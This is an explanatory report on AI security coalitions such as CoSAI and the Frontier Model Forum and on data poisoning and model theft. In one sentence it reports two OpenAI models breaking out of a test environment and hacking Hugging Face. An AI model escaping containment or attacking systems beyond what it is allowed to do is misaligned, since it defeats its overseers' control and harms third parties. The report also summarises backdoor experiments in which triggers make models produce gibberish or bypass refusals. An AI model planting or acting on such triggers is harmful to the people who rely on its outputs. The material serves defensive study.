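# Industry security coalitions and shared open-source tools against data poisoning and model theft

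## How a model is made and where it can be attacked

An AI security coalition is a standing body in which several companies jointly produce guidance, software or threat information to protect AI systems from attack. Since 2023, AI companies, including direct rivals, have set up several, such as the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and the Frontier Model Forum. Data poisoning and model theft recur as threats in the founding documents. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. In model theft, someone copies the model's files or imitates its behaviour. Where attackers can do either depends on how companies build a model and pass it on.

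### From web pages to a product

Heron is an imaginary language model, a program that predicts words from the words around them. Its developer needs an enormous amount of text to make the predictions good. Much of that text would probably come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies more than two billion web pages about once a month and gives the archive away. The archive goes back to 2008 and now exceeds ten petabytes, or ten million gigabytes. Heron's developer filters the pages and adds some books and academic papers to make a dataset.

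Training turns the dataset into weights. Software has the model guess the next word in one passage after another and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the guesses improve. The weights are those numbers, stored in files, and whoever has the files can run the model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) distinguishes the weights, which training produces, from the architecture, the rules that designers set in advance for passing information through the model. The difference matters a lot for security because programmers can read an architecture's code line by line but can't check billions of weights that way. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says the risk in distributing models is so high partly because the files are large, opaque and hard to inspect.

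Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset. Heron's developer would do some fine-tuning before release to make the model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

The developer then decides who gets the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on a rented server or, if the model is small enough, a laptop. The OECD reports in *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* that such models made up over half of those commercially available in April 2025. People often call them "open source", but few are fully so. Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, change and reuse, and a fully open-source model would also come with its training data and training code. The research institute Ai2 is an exception, having also released the full dataset behind the first of its OLMo models, according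 to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers.

Suppose Heron is open-weight. Its developer uploads the files to a model hub, a website where people publish and download models. The dominant hub is Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026). That number changes quickly. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), published in July, draws on 2,942,466 public model records from the site. Only 97,940 of those models, about 3 percent, had more than 100 downloads, so an attacker who wants to affect many users has a fairly short list of models worth tampering with or imitating. The site also hosts over 800,000 datasets and more than a million small web applications, called Spaces, according to *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026).

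An insurance company now downloads Heron, fine-tunes it on its own claims letters and offers the result to customers through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. The customers' software sends and receives text, while the model runs on machines that the insurer owns or rents, and the weights never leave those machines.

### Where an attacker can get in

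*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's life into 32 stages across four layers: data, model, distribution and application. A new stage starts wherever the likely attackers, the exposed material or the means of access change. Five steps are enough for Heron.

| Step | What an attacker could corrupt or copy | Who is harmed |
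|---|---|---|
| Collecting web pages | Plant text on pages that the crawler will copy | The developer, and anyone else who trains on the same pages |
| Training | Tamper with training examples from inside the company, or copy the weight files before release | The developer and, after tampering, every later user |
| Publishing on a hub | Replace the files, or upload a malicious model under a similar name | Everyone who downloads it |
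| Downloading and fine-tuning | Hide malicious code in a model file or a software library, or poison the claims letters | The insurer and its customers |
| Serving through an API | Send masses of questions and train a rival model on the answers | The insurer, and the developer if it sells access too |

Batzolis and colleagues write that a compromise in the data layer spreads through every layer after it, and that controls at the point of use can seldom repair what went wrong in training. Harm can also pass from use back into training. If Heron's developer trains the next version on user feedback, hostile users can write part of the training data. All of this comes from what Batzolis and colleagues describe as a synthesis of earlier literature, so it shows how harm could spread but does not estimate how often it does.

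The risk of theft depends on whether the developer releases the weights. Once Heron's weights are on a hub, they are no longer secret. A company that sells access only through an API, as Anthropic does with Claude, could lose exclusive control of its model if someone copied the files even once. Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, a catalogue of AI risks, lists the theft of a model's files separately from reverse engineering, the reconstruction of a model from outside. Google warns that insiders, or outsiders who have hijacked an insider's account, can take the files. Its real-world example is Meta's Llama model family. Meta wanted to review people before giving them the weights, but a leak put copies online without any review.

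The insurer could use a hash or a digital signature, both old tools of computer security, to detect whether someone had swapped Heron's files on their way from the developer. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A digital signature is a code that a publisher computes from a file with a secret key; anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. Either check works only if the insurer gets the genuine hash or public key from a source it trusts.

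Neither would reveal poisoned web pages. Such checks establish only that data match what the source published, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (New Zealand's NCSC, 2026), joint guidance from cyber security agencies of eight countries. If someone tampered with a file before publication, its fingerprint would still match. Checking Heron's own files would also miss a malicious adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. CoSAI has a project on the wider problem of establishing who trained a model and whether anyone has tampered with it since.

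### Why the exposure is shared

A software supply chain consists of the components a product depends on that other people wrote, together with the channels that deliver them. AI products tend to have long supply chains. The transformers library, Hugging Face's standard code for loading and running models, depends directly or indirectly on 305 other packages, according to *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*. An ordinary and very popular library for fetching web pages depends on 14. Each package has its own maintainers, whose passwords an attacker could steal.

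The length of the supply chain alone would make security expensive for each company, but the problem is also shared because competitors' supply chains overlap, beginning with the data. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study that found that at least 64 percent of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its archive, and says that more than 80 percent of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from it. More recently, PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* described a November 2025 investigation by The Atlantic, which named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon as companies that have trained models on the archive. An attacker has to plant a page only once for it to reach multiple developers, though each filters the pages in its own way, so a page that gets past one filter may be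 caught by another.

Hubs are the next place where different developers' work meets. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched other people's work for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. It found 21,313 mentions in the code of 5,040 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It also found 419 models that others had fine-tuned from the flagged models, and 1,239 Spaces that used them.

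One small model that sorts text by sentiment, with more than 655,000 downloads, is flagged because it is saved in the pickle format. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving data, and a program that opens a pickle file also runs any commands hidden inside it. The model is used in 449 projects and 82 Spaces. Others have fine-tuned it into 24 more models, only four of which have moved to a safer format.

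These counts measure exposure and are only weak evidence of harm. A line of code that names a model may never run, and the most-mentioned model in the study is a dummy that Hugging Face uses for testing. Nguyen and colleagues did not look for victims. More worryingly, among the recurring patterns in the 1,156 code files they analysed closely, they found no sign of anyone checking where a model came from before loading it.

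Libraries spread flaws in two ways, and the slower one is through copied code. In 2024 the security firm Oligo found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its models, opened pickle data from the network without checking the sender, which let an outsider run commands on the machine. Meta fixed it in October 2024. Oligo then found nearly identical code in software from NVIDIA and Modular and in the widely used open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* (2025) traces the pattern to developers who copied code from one another, in places line for line. The faulty SGLang file opens with a note that it was adapted from vLLM.

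Oligo Security sells protection against this kind of flaw, and its evidence of danger comes from its own demonstrations. The flaw is beyond dispute, since four of the software makers issued fixes, but a fix at one company did nothing for the others until someone told them about the problem. NVIDIA and vLLM issued fixes in May 2025, seven months after Meta, and Modular followed in June. When Oligo published, SGLang had only incomplete fixes, and a Microsoft research project had none. SGLang lists xAI, NVIDIA, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's cloud service among its adopters.

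The faster way is to break into the library itself. On 24 March 2026, the hacking group TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The malicious code stole passwords and access keys. According to an analysis of download records relayed by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), there were 46,996 downloads in the 46 minutes the two versions were available. Of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 percent had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases.

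Download counts are a poor measure of victims, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* gives a later estimate in its title and notes that other estimates differ considerably. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to a break-in five days earlier at Trivy, an open-source security tool that scans other software for weaknesses.

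Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, was hit and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Another gang, Lapsus$, later claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor. Unconfirmed reports said this included some of the customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. That could have happened without a mistake by any of the three AI companies, because they all bought data from Mercor, which used a free library that somebody else maintained.

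A single company can filter its own dataset, check the hash of what it downloads, and wait a while before installing new versions of a library. It cannot clean the public web or inspect every model on a hub, and if it pays to repair a common library, its rivals get the repair for free. This case for joint work is stronger for poisoned data and malicious files than for theft, because a developer keeps its unreleased weights on machines it controls, and guarding them is mostly its own job. Theft becomes a shared risk when rivals run the same software on those machines. Oligo Security says an intruder could use the flaw that spread from project to project to copy model data, among other things.

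## What an AI security coalition is and what the main ones have produced

AI security coalitions let companies share the cost of work that benefits them all. Many groups now describe themselves in similar words, so the term needs a clear definition. A coalition must have several member companies, be permanent enough to have procedures, and jointly produce work meant to protect AI systems from attack.

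### Borderline cases

Google wrote its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) alone and published it in 2023. It later came to include a map of AI risks and the controls against them. In September 2025 Google donated the data behind the map to CoSAI (CoSAI, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025), and the data became the CoSAI Risk Map. The content stayed much the same at first, but Google no longer controlled it alone. Outsiders can propose changes, and a board drawn from many companies approves official releases. In February 2026 Cisco similarly donated Project CodeGuard, which deals with the security of code that AI writes (CoSAI, 2026).

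The Open Secure AI Alliance is a more doubtful case. NVIDIA launched it on 27 July 2026 with a blog post, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which lists partners and appeals to policymakers but describes no board or voting rules. At that point the alliance looked more like a joint letter than an organisation. On 14 September the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts many large open-source projects, announced that the alliance was joining it. Organisations can now enrol through the foundation, and the alliance posts draft proposals for public comment, so it can be counted as a standing body.

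A vendor that leads a coalition can influence what the coalition argues for, though that does not disqualify the coalition. NVIDIA, for example, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and in its statement it asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

A government programme can do similar work without being a coalition. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes Gold Eagle, which the White House launched in July 2026. The government runs it and wants it to become a clearing house for reports of weaknesses in open-source software and in the systems of American critical infrastructure companies. Private companies are also meant to take part.

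The projects that repair ordinary open-source software are easier to confuse with AI security coalitions, because they were created in response to AI. AI models have become so good at finding flaws that maintainers of popular software cannot keep up. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts a large part of internet traffic, said its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. IBM and Red Hat responded with Lightwell in May 2026, the security company Chainguard with Athena in mid-June, and the Linux Foundation with Akrites at the end of June. Lightwell is in effect one company's project, since IBM owns Red Hat.

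All three aim to get flaws in general software fixed faster, and none specifically protects models. AI companies still benefit because they run a lot of open-source software. The flaw that developers copied from Llama Stack into other projects, for example, was an ordinary programming mistake. But installing every patch does not stop a model from being trained on a poisoned web page, or stop a rival from copying the model through repeated queries.

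Poireault counts the Open Secure AI Alliance among these repair efforts, with some reason, since NVIDIA's statement includes a promise to fix and disclose vulnerabilities and cites Akrites as a foundation for the work. The alliance is an AI security coalition only because its partners also work on problems specific to AI, such as safe file formats for weights and controls on AI agents (models that act through software tools as well as answering questions).

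### Who belongs, who pays and who decides

Four bodies fit the definition and differ a lot in how they work.

| Body | Founded | Who belongs | Who pays and decides | What an outsider can take from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | July 2024 | More than 45 partner organisations | Sponsors pay dues, and each may have one vote on the board | Papers, the Risk Map and code, free of charge |
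| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Six AI companies | Industry pays; each company has a board seat | Public briefs and reports |
| OpenSSF AI/ML working group | 2023 | Anyone who wants to take part | The parent foundation raises the money and oversees the work | A model signing specification and related software |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | July 2026 | 122 listed partners in October 2026 | A Linux Foundation project since September 2026 | Members' own open-source tools and a draft proposal |

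Google spent about a year assembling CoSAI before its launch on 18 July 2024, according to Google security executives Adkins and Venables (2024) in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. The 13 other founders included OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group* (2024) lists Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google, IBM, Intel and PayPal as the founding Premier Sponsors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon joined without that status. Meta joined as a Premier Sponsor in February 2026, according to OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026). The latest count, in CoSAI's *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI*, is more than 45 partners.

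CoSAI is a project of OASIS Open, an international consortium that develops standards and open-source software. Under OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022), each sponsor that has paid its dues may appoint one voting member of the Project Governing Board, however much it pays. The technical steering committee sends one more member. The board approves official releases and must give contributors at least 14 days' notice before it votes. Premier and founding sponsors can also choose a member of the technical committee.

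Anyone else may contribute text or code after signing a licence agreement, and may become a maintainer who reviews other people's changes, but neither role comes with a vote on the board. People from Google and Cisco co-chair the board, and CoSAI names people from IBM and Anthropic as co-chairs of the technical committee. Competitors therefore share the editing as well as the costs. The editors of CoSAI's first paper on supply chains came from Google and HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products.

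The Frontier Model Forum is smaller and more selective. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, a company that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models (the most capable ones) at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute. Security people hold at least the top positions on CoSAI's board, while four of the Forum's six board members hold posts in policy or public affairs.

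The Forum had revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in 2025, which has to cover its work on biology, cyber risk, AI security and companies' risk management frameworks. It also manages a separate fund that has allocated more than $10 million to safety research. The annual report describes two of the fund's grants in detail, and both paid for tests of whether models could help someone make biological weapons. The fund's size is therefore a poor measure of how much the Forum spends on protecting models from theft or tampering.

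The AI/ML working group is one of many in the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which is part of the Linux Foundation. *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) separates working groups from software projects but lets anyone take part in either, whether or not their employer is a member. OpenSSF raises money for both. It says its Governing Board oversees the budget, while a Technical Advisory Council is responsible for the technical work. An engineer at a small company can therefore help write the AI/ML group's documents without the company paying anything, as in CoSAI, but has no say over the budget.

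Press counts of the Open Secure AI Alliance's members differ mostly because it grew so fast. *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance* (Kelley, 2026) appeared on the day of the launch. A day later, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) put the number at nearly 40. A week after that, SiliconANGLE published *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). NVIDIA's own list had 122 names in late October, including NVIDIA. NVIDIA calls them all "inaugural partners", although most must have joined after the launch. The number of independent companies is slightly lower because the list counts Red Hat separately from IBM, and GitHub separately from its parent, Microsoft.

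Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were missing at the launch. In October they were still missing, as was Meta, although the list includes Wiz, a security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025. Muncaster found no clear reason for the absences and quoted Kevin Kirkwood, security chief of the software company Exabeam, as saying, "The major frontier model developers need to be at the table". Several other developers of large models joined, including Mistral, Cohere, SpaceXAI, Amazon and Microsoft.

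All six of the Forum's companies have belonged to CoSAI since Meta joined, but only two of them, Amazon and Microsoft, belong to the alliance. This makes CoSAI the only one of the three whose members include the makers of the leading closed models, NVIDIA and a broad range of security firms.

### Which attacks they cover

In its charter, CoSAI (2024) lists model theft and the poisoning of training data as its first two examples of risks to reduce. Its other examples include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input text, and several ways of extracting private information from a model. The charter excludes misinformation, hallucinations (false statements a model generates), hateful content, bias, and the use of AI to write malware or phishing messages. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) extended the exclusions to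 ethics, fairness, explainability, consumer privacy and safety.

Roughly speaking, CoSAI deals with attacks on AI systems, but not with the harm a working system can do. If criminals poisoned Heron so that it recommended a fake bank, that would fall within CoSAI's scope, but using an untouched Heron to write fraudulent emails in a real bank's name would not.

The division is not absolute, since CoSAI says its cyber defence workstream also plans to recommend ways to prevent the abuse of public language models. But it will probably last, because OASIS Open lets a project clarify or narrow its binding scope, not widen it.

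The Frontier Model Forum focuses on severe risks to the public, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, which CoSAI mostly leaves out. It also covers attacks on models because frontier models are valuable targets. Its list of information for members to share includes vulnerabilities, such as data poisoning, and threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them. The theft of Heron would concern the Forum mainly if Heron were powerful enough to let a thief do great damage.

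NVIDIA's founding statement for the Open Secure AI Alliance is mainly about which tools defenders are allowed to use, and it mentions neither data poisoning nor the theft of weights. Shortly before the alliance launched, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Safety filters on commercial American models blocked parts of the investigation because they could not tell attackers from defenders. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. NVIDIA took this as proof that defenders need open models.

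The incident supports the point that defenders should not depend entirely on a tool that can refuse to work in an emergency. It has little bearing on whether releasing weights makes AI safer overall, because attackers can run GLM 5.2 too.

### Advice, specifications, software and secrets

The four bodies have published a lot of guidance, which each company has to put into practice itself. CoSAI's 2025 paper on the AI supply chain, a typical example, advises developers to keep a manifest for each dataset that lists the exact version and origin of every source, hashes of the contents, statistics on the text, and each processing step.

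CoSAI also wants developers to record the mixture, the proportions in which training draws on different sources. Its example is 80 percent from high-confidence sources, 15 percent from trusted news and 5 percent from forums. The advice covers an easily overlooked attack in which someone inside the company raises the share of a forum full of planted posts. No hash would reveal the change because every file would stay the same. CoSAI published the paper with an unfilled placeholder where a link to more material on other frameworks should be.

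The Forum also publishes guidance. Its July 2024 brief on foundational security practices describes how frontier developers approach security, and a November 2024 brief covers the use of AI for cyber defence.

A technical specification is more exact, fixing a format or procedure in enough detail that programs by different makers can work together. One example is the OpenSSF group's specification for model signing, which binds a publisher's identity to the exact files of a model. If there were only guidance to sign models, Heron's developer could produce a signature that the insurer's software could not read.

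Software takes the least work to adopt, and it is the Open Secure AI Alliance's strongest area, but the tools in NVIDIA's statement come mainly from individual members. NVIDIA released a framework that makes the behaviour of AI agents easier to test and trace, Microsoft contributed a system in which several AI agents look for exploitable bugs, and SpaceXAI published the code of its programming agent. Hugging Face offered Safetensors, a file format that stores model weights and cannot carry hidden commands, to a different body, the PyTorch Foundation. These tools are useful whoever made them, but they are weak evidence that the alliance itself produces much, since the members could have released all of them without it.

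The alliance's most clearly joint product so far is a proposal called SAFE, which it presented in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference. SAFE stands for Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, although SiliconANGLE and Kerravala (2026), in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat*, both called it a set of guidelines. The exchange would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, warn the parties affected, and turn recurring failures into shared controls. In early September the proposal was still a request for comments, and companies could not yet send incident reports to the exchange.

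A description of an unrepaired weakness would help attackers as much as defenders, so its value to defenders depends on few people having it. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange such information among themselves. CoSAI would find it hard to do the same because OASIS Open requires its projects to hold their official and technical discussions on publicly visible tools and to post the outcome of each board meeting. That openness lets a small company use everything CoSAI makes, but it also makes CoSAI unsuitable for exchanging secrets between rivals.

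### What "Non-Standards Track" means

CoSAI's supply chain paper ends with a notice that it is a "Non-Standards Track" product, which means it cannot become an OASIS Standard. According to OASIS Open's *Technical Committee (TC) Process FAQ*, this track is for explanatory or educational material that cannot be implemented directly. OASIS also cannot submit documents on this track to official standards bodies.

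OASIS Open's *OASIS TC Handbook* adds that documents off the standards track may not contain language that counts as a binding requirement. CoSAI's paper nevertheless repeatedly uses the word "must", as in its statement that organisations "must implement rigorous source control". In practice, such statements are firm advice, and an auditor could check whether a company had followed them, but no company can claim to conform to the paper as a product conforms to a standard.

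The notice also affects patents. Contributors to a standards-track document take on obligations about their patents, so that other companies can build on the result with less fear of a lawsuit. CoSAI's paper created no such obligations for its contributors. CoSAI's code, however, comes under the Apache 2.0 licence, which includes a patent licence from the contributors.

CoSAI's governing board reviewed the paper, despite its label, and approved it on 12 June 2025. CoSAI can still write a specification later. The rules for OASIS projects allow a board that includes at least two sponsors to approve one by a special majority.

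### Data poisoning in the CoSAI Risk Map

CoSAI's Risk Map is meant to connect each risk to a remedy and a responsible party. CoSAI describes four parts: the components of an AI system, the risks to them, the controls that reduce those risks, and seven roles that companies play, which it calls personas. One company can have several roles.

Someone at Heron's developer who wants to know what to do about poisoned web pages would look up the entry "Data Poisoning". In the original map, Google's *Risks*, this entry covers adding, changing or deleting training data to make a model worse, push its answers in a chosen direction or install a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. CoSAI (2025) adds that poison gets in while a company prepares its data, takes effect in training, and can come back each time the company retrains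 the model.

The Risk Map links data poisoning to five specific controls.

| Control | What it requires | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data sanitisation | Find poisoned data and remove or repair it | Model provider, data provider |
| Integrity management | Protect data, models and code against tampering, for example with signatures | Model provider, data provider, company that serves the model |
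| Access controls | Limit who inside the company can reach datasets and weights | Model provider, data provider, company that serves the model |
| Inventory management | Keep track of all data, code, models and processing tools | Model provider, data provider |
| Secure-by-default tools | Choose machine learning software and hardware with safe standard settings | Platform provider, company that serves the model, agent provider, application developer |

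General measures such as threat detection and red teaming (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses) apply to every risk on the map.

Heron's developer is a model provider, and an organisation that supplies its training text, such as Common Crawl, is a data provider. The insurance company that puts Heron into a product is an application developer. Google's version assigns responsibility for data poisoning to "model creators", a group that includes anyone who trains a model for their own use. The insurer fine-tuned Heron on claims letters, so it is also a model creator and should check the letters for poisoned data.

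The last row of the table appears to omit model providers by mistake. The control covers training tools, and model providers do most of the training. In its original list, Google also assigned this control to model creators. A developer who checked only the entries for its own role would miss one of the five controls.

A bigger weakness is that only sanitisation deals with poison on a genuine web page. The other four controls protect data against tampering by insiders or intruders, so they don't stop poison that the publisher wrote into the page. An inventory would at least show afterwards which models had been trained on the page. The map gives developers the task of finding and removing poisoned data but no method for recognising it, and it cannot make data providers clean their data.

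For theft, the map keeps Google's separate entries for stolen files ("model exfiltration") and reverse engineering. The remedies for exfiltration include access controls. Google lists the companies that use a model in their products as the ones who can prevent reverse engineering, because they can limit how many questions each customer asks. If a developer licensed a closed model to an insurer, the insurer would be the one to spot a rival harvesting answers, though the developer would have more to lose. A contract could address this mismatch, but the map does not.

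### Other names for the same attacks

Several catalogues existed before CoSAI's map. The best known are MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP list for language models, and a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, uses ATLAS to catalogue techniques for attacking AI, each with its own identifier. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, ranks the ten most important risks for applications built on language models.

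| Catalogue | Name for poisoning | Name for theft |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI Risk Map | Data poisoning | Model exfiltration; model reverse engineering |
| MITRE ATLAS | Poison training data, with related techniques for datasets and supply chains | Separate techniques for extracting a model through queries, taking files and stealing intellectual property |
| OWASP list, 2025 | Data and model poisoning | No entry of its own |
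| NIST taxonomy of attacks, 2025 | Poisoning attacks, divided partly by the attacker's aim | Model extraction, one of the privacy attacks |

The catalogues differ because they serve different readers. ATLAS follows the attacker's steps, so one theft can involve several techniques. OWASP writes for people who build applications, many of whom rent a model and so have no weights to steal. Its first list, from 2023, had an entry for model theft, but the 2025 edition treats copying through an API as part of "unbounded consumption", the excessive use of a model. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks on machine learning itself and puts model extraction next to attacks that reveal training data. Stealing a disk that holds the weights does not fit easily into that scheme.

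CoSAI has cross-referenced its risks to ATLAS and the OWASP list, and its controls to another NIST document, the AI Risk Management Framework. CoSAI warns that these links are approximate and that the owners of the other catalogues have not endorsed them. The warning is justified, since CoSAI's notes contain mistakes. For example, they define the NIST code MS as "Manage", when it stands for "Measure". They also list the use of unauthorised training data under OWASP's poisoning entry, although a company can break copyright law without anyone attacking its model.

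A common vocabulary should let a warning from one company reach the right people at another. CoSAI notes that people also call data poisoning "training data attacks", "backdoor injection via data" and "data contamination". A security team that searches past incidents for one of these names could miss reports filed under the others. The Risk Map is also available as structured data files, so a company's software can look up a risk and fetch the matching controls, but only if everyone uses the same labels.

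Others have begun to use the labels, though not always with the same meanings. FINOS's *CCC.GenAI.TH02*, an entry in a threat catalogue from the financial industry's open-source foundation, links data poisoning to SAIF, the OWASP list and ATLAS. FINOS also links the entry to an ATLAS technique for poisoning the documents that a model looks up while answering a question. CoSAI's current map lists that as a separate risk. The distinction is useful because removing the bad document fixes the problem at once, whereas a model trained on poisoned data may need retraining.

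CoSAI's founders complained in 2024 of a "patchwork of guidelines and standards". The problem remained in May 2026, when CoSAI joined NIST, two OWASP projects and several other organisations in MOSAIC, an effort to make AI security guidance clear and consistent. The announcement, Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026), lists no AI company among the charter members. MOSAIC therefore coordinates the organisations that write the guidance, and AI companies take part only through bodies such as CoSAI.

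## Data poisoning and how little bad data it takes

CoSAI's Risk Map makes developers responsible for removing poisoned training data, but there may be very little of it to find. In experiments published in October 2025, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Poisoning and its neighbours

People also use "poisoning" for attacks that don't alter the training data. It helps to distinguish these from data poisoning because they need different remedies.

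| Attack on Heron | What the attacker changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Text that Heron will train on | Remove the text and, usually, retrain |
| Tampering with weights | Heron's finished weight files | Go back to the developer's genuine files |
| Malicious code in a model file | Commands that run when someone opens the file | Delete the file and clean the computer |
| Prompt injection | Text that the finished Heron reads while working | Remove the text; Heron's weights are still fine |

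The table omits backdoors because a backdoor is a result, which an attacker can achieve in more than one way. Someone could poison web pages before Heron is trained, or download the finished model, train a backdoor into it and upload the altered copy under a similar name. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft security researchers, similarly treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as two ways to make a coding agent run malicious commands.

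Besides creating a backdoor, poisoning could make Heron worse at everything, or make it recommend one car brand to every user without any trigger. Attackers can also combine methods, for example by using poisoned data to create a backdoor and later delivering the trigger through prompt injection.

### The 250-document experiments

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to measure how much poisoned data a backdoor needs. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Half of them trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The other half, which were all from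 the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. Each contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase and a long run of random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

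The researchers judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, which is very high for gibberish. Each model continued 300 test passages, once with the trigger and once without. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, enough to noticeably degrade the text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

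A set of experiments that needed less compute started from a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of Meta's open-weight models, to refuse harmful requests unless they included the trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The researchers found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger. If this carries over to the insurer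 that fine-tunes Heron, adding thousands of clean claims letters would not make a few dozen poisoned ones harmless.

### Why a fixed number favours the attacker

Earlier poisoning studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares that amount with a 0.1 percent share for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

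| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1 percent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If poisoning requires a fixed number of documents, an attacker has to write no more of them for a large model than for a small one. A fixed share would make large models fairly safe, because the attacker would have to write 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest. Larger datasets are probably also easier to get poisoned documents into, since a developer who needs more text has to draw on more websites. They are harder to defend too, as only about one token in 619,000 was poisoned in the largest dataset.

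This reasoning applies to narrow backdoors. An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general does need a certain share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their data contained poison, and compared how well each predicted clean text. The damage roughly followed the formula

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

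where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are positive numbers that vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. With 250 documents, ε shrinks as the dataset grows, and the general damage would normally shrink with it.

### How far the result reaches

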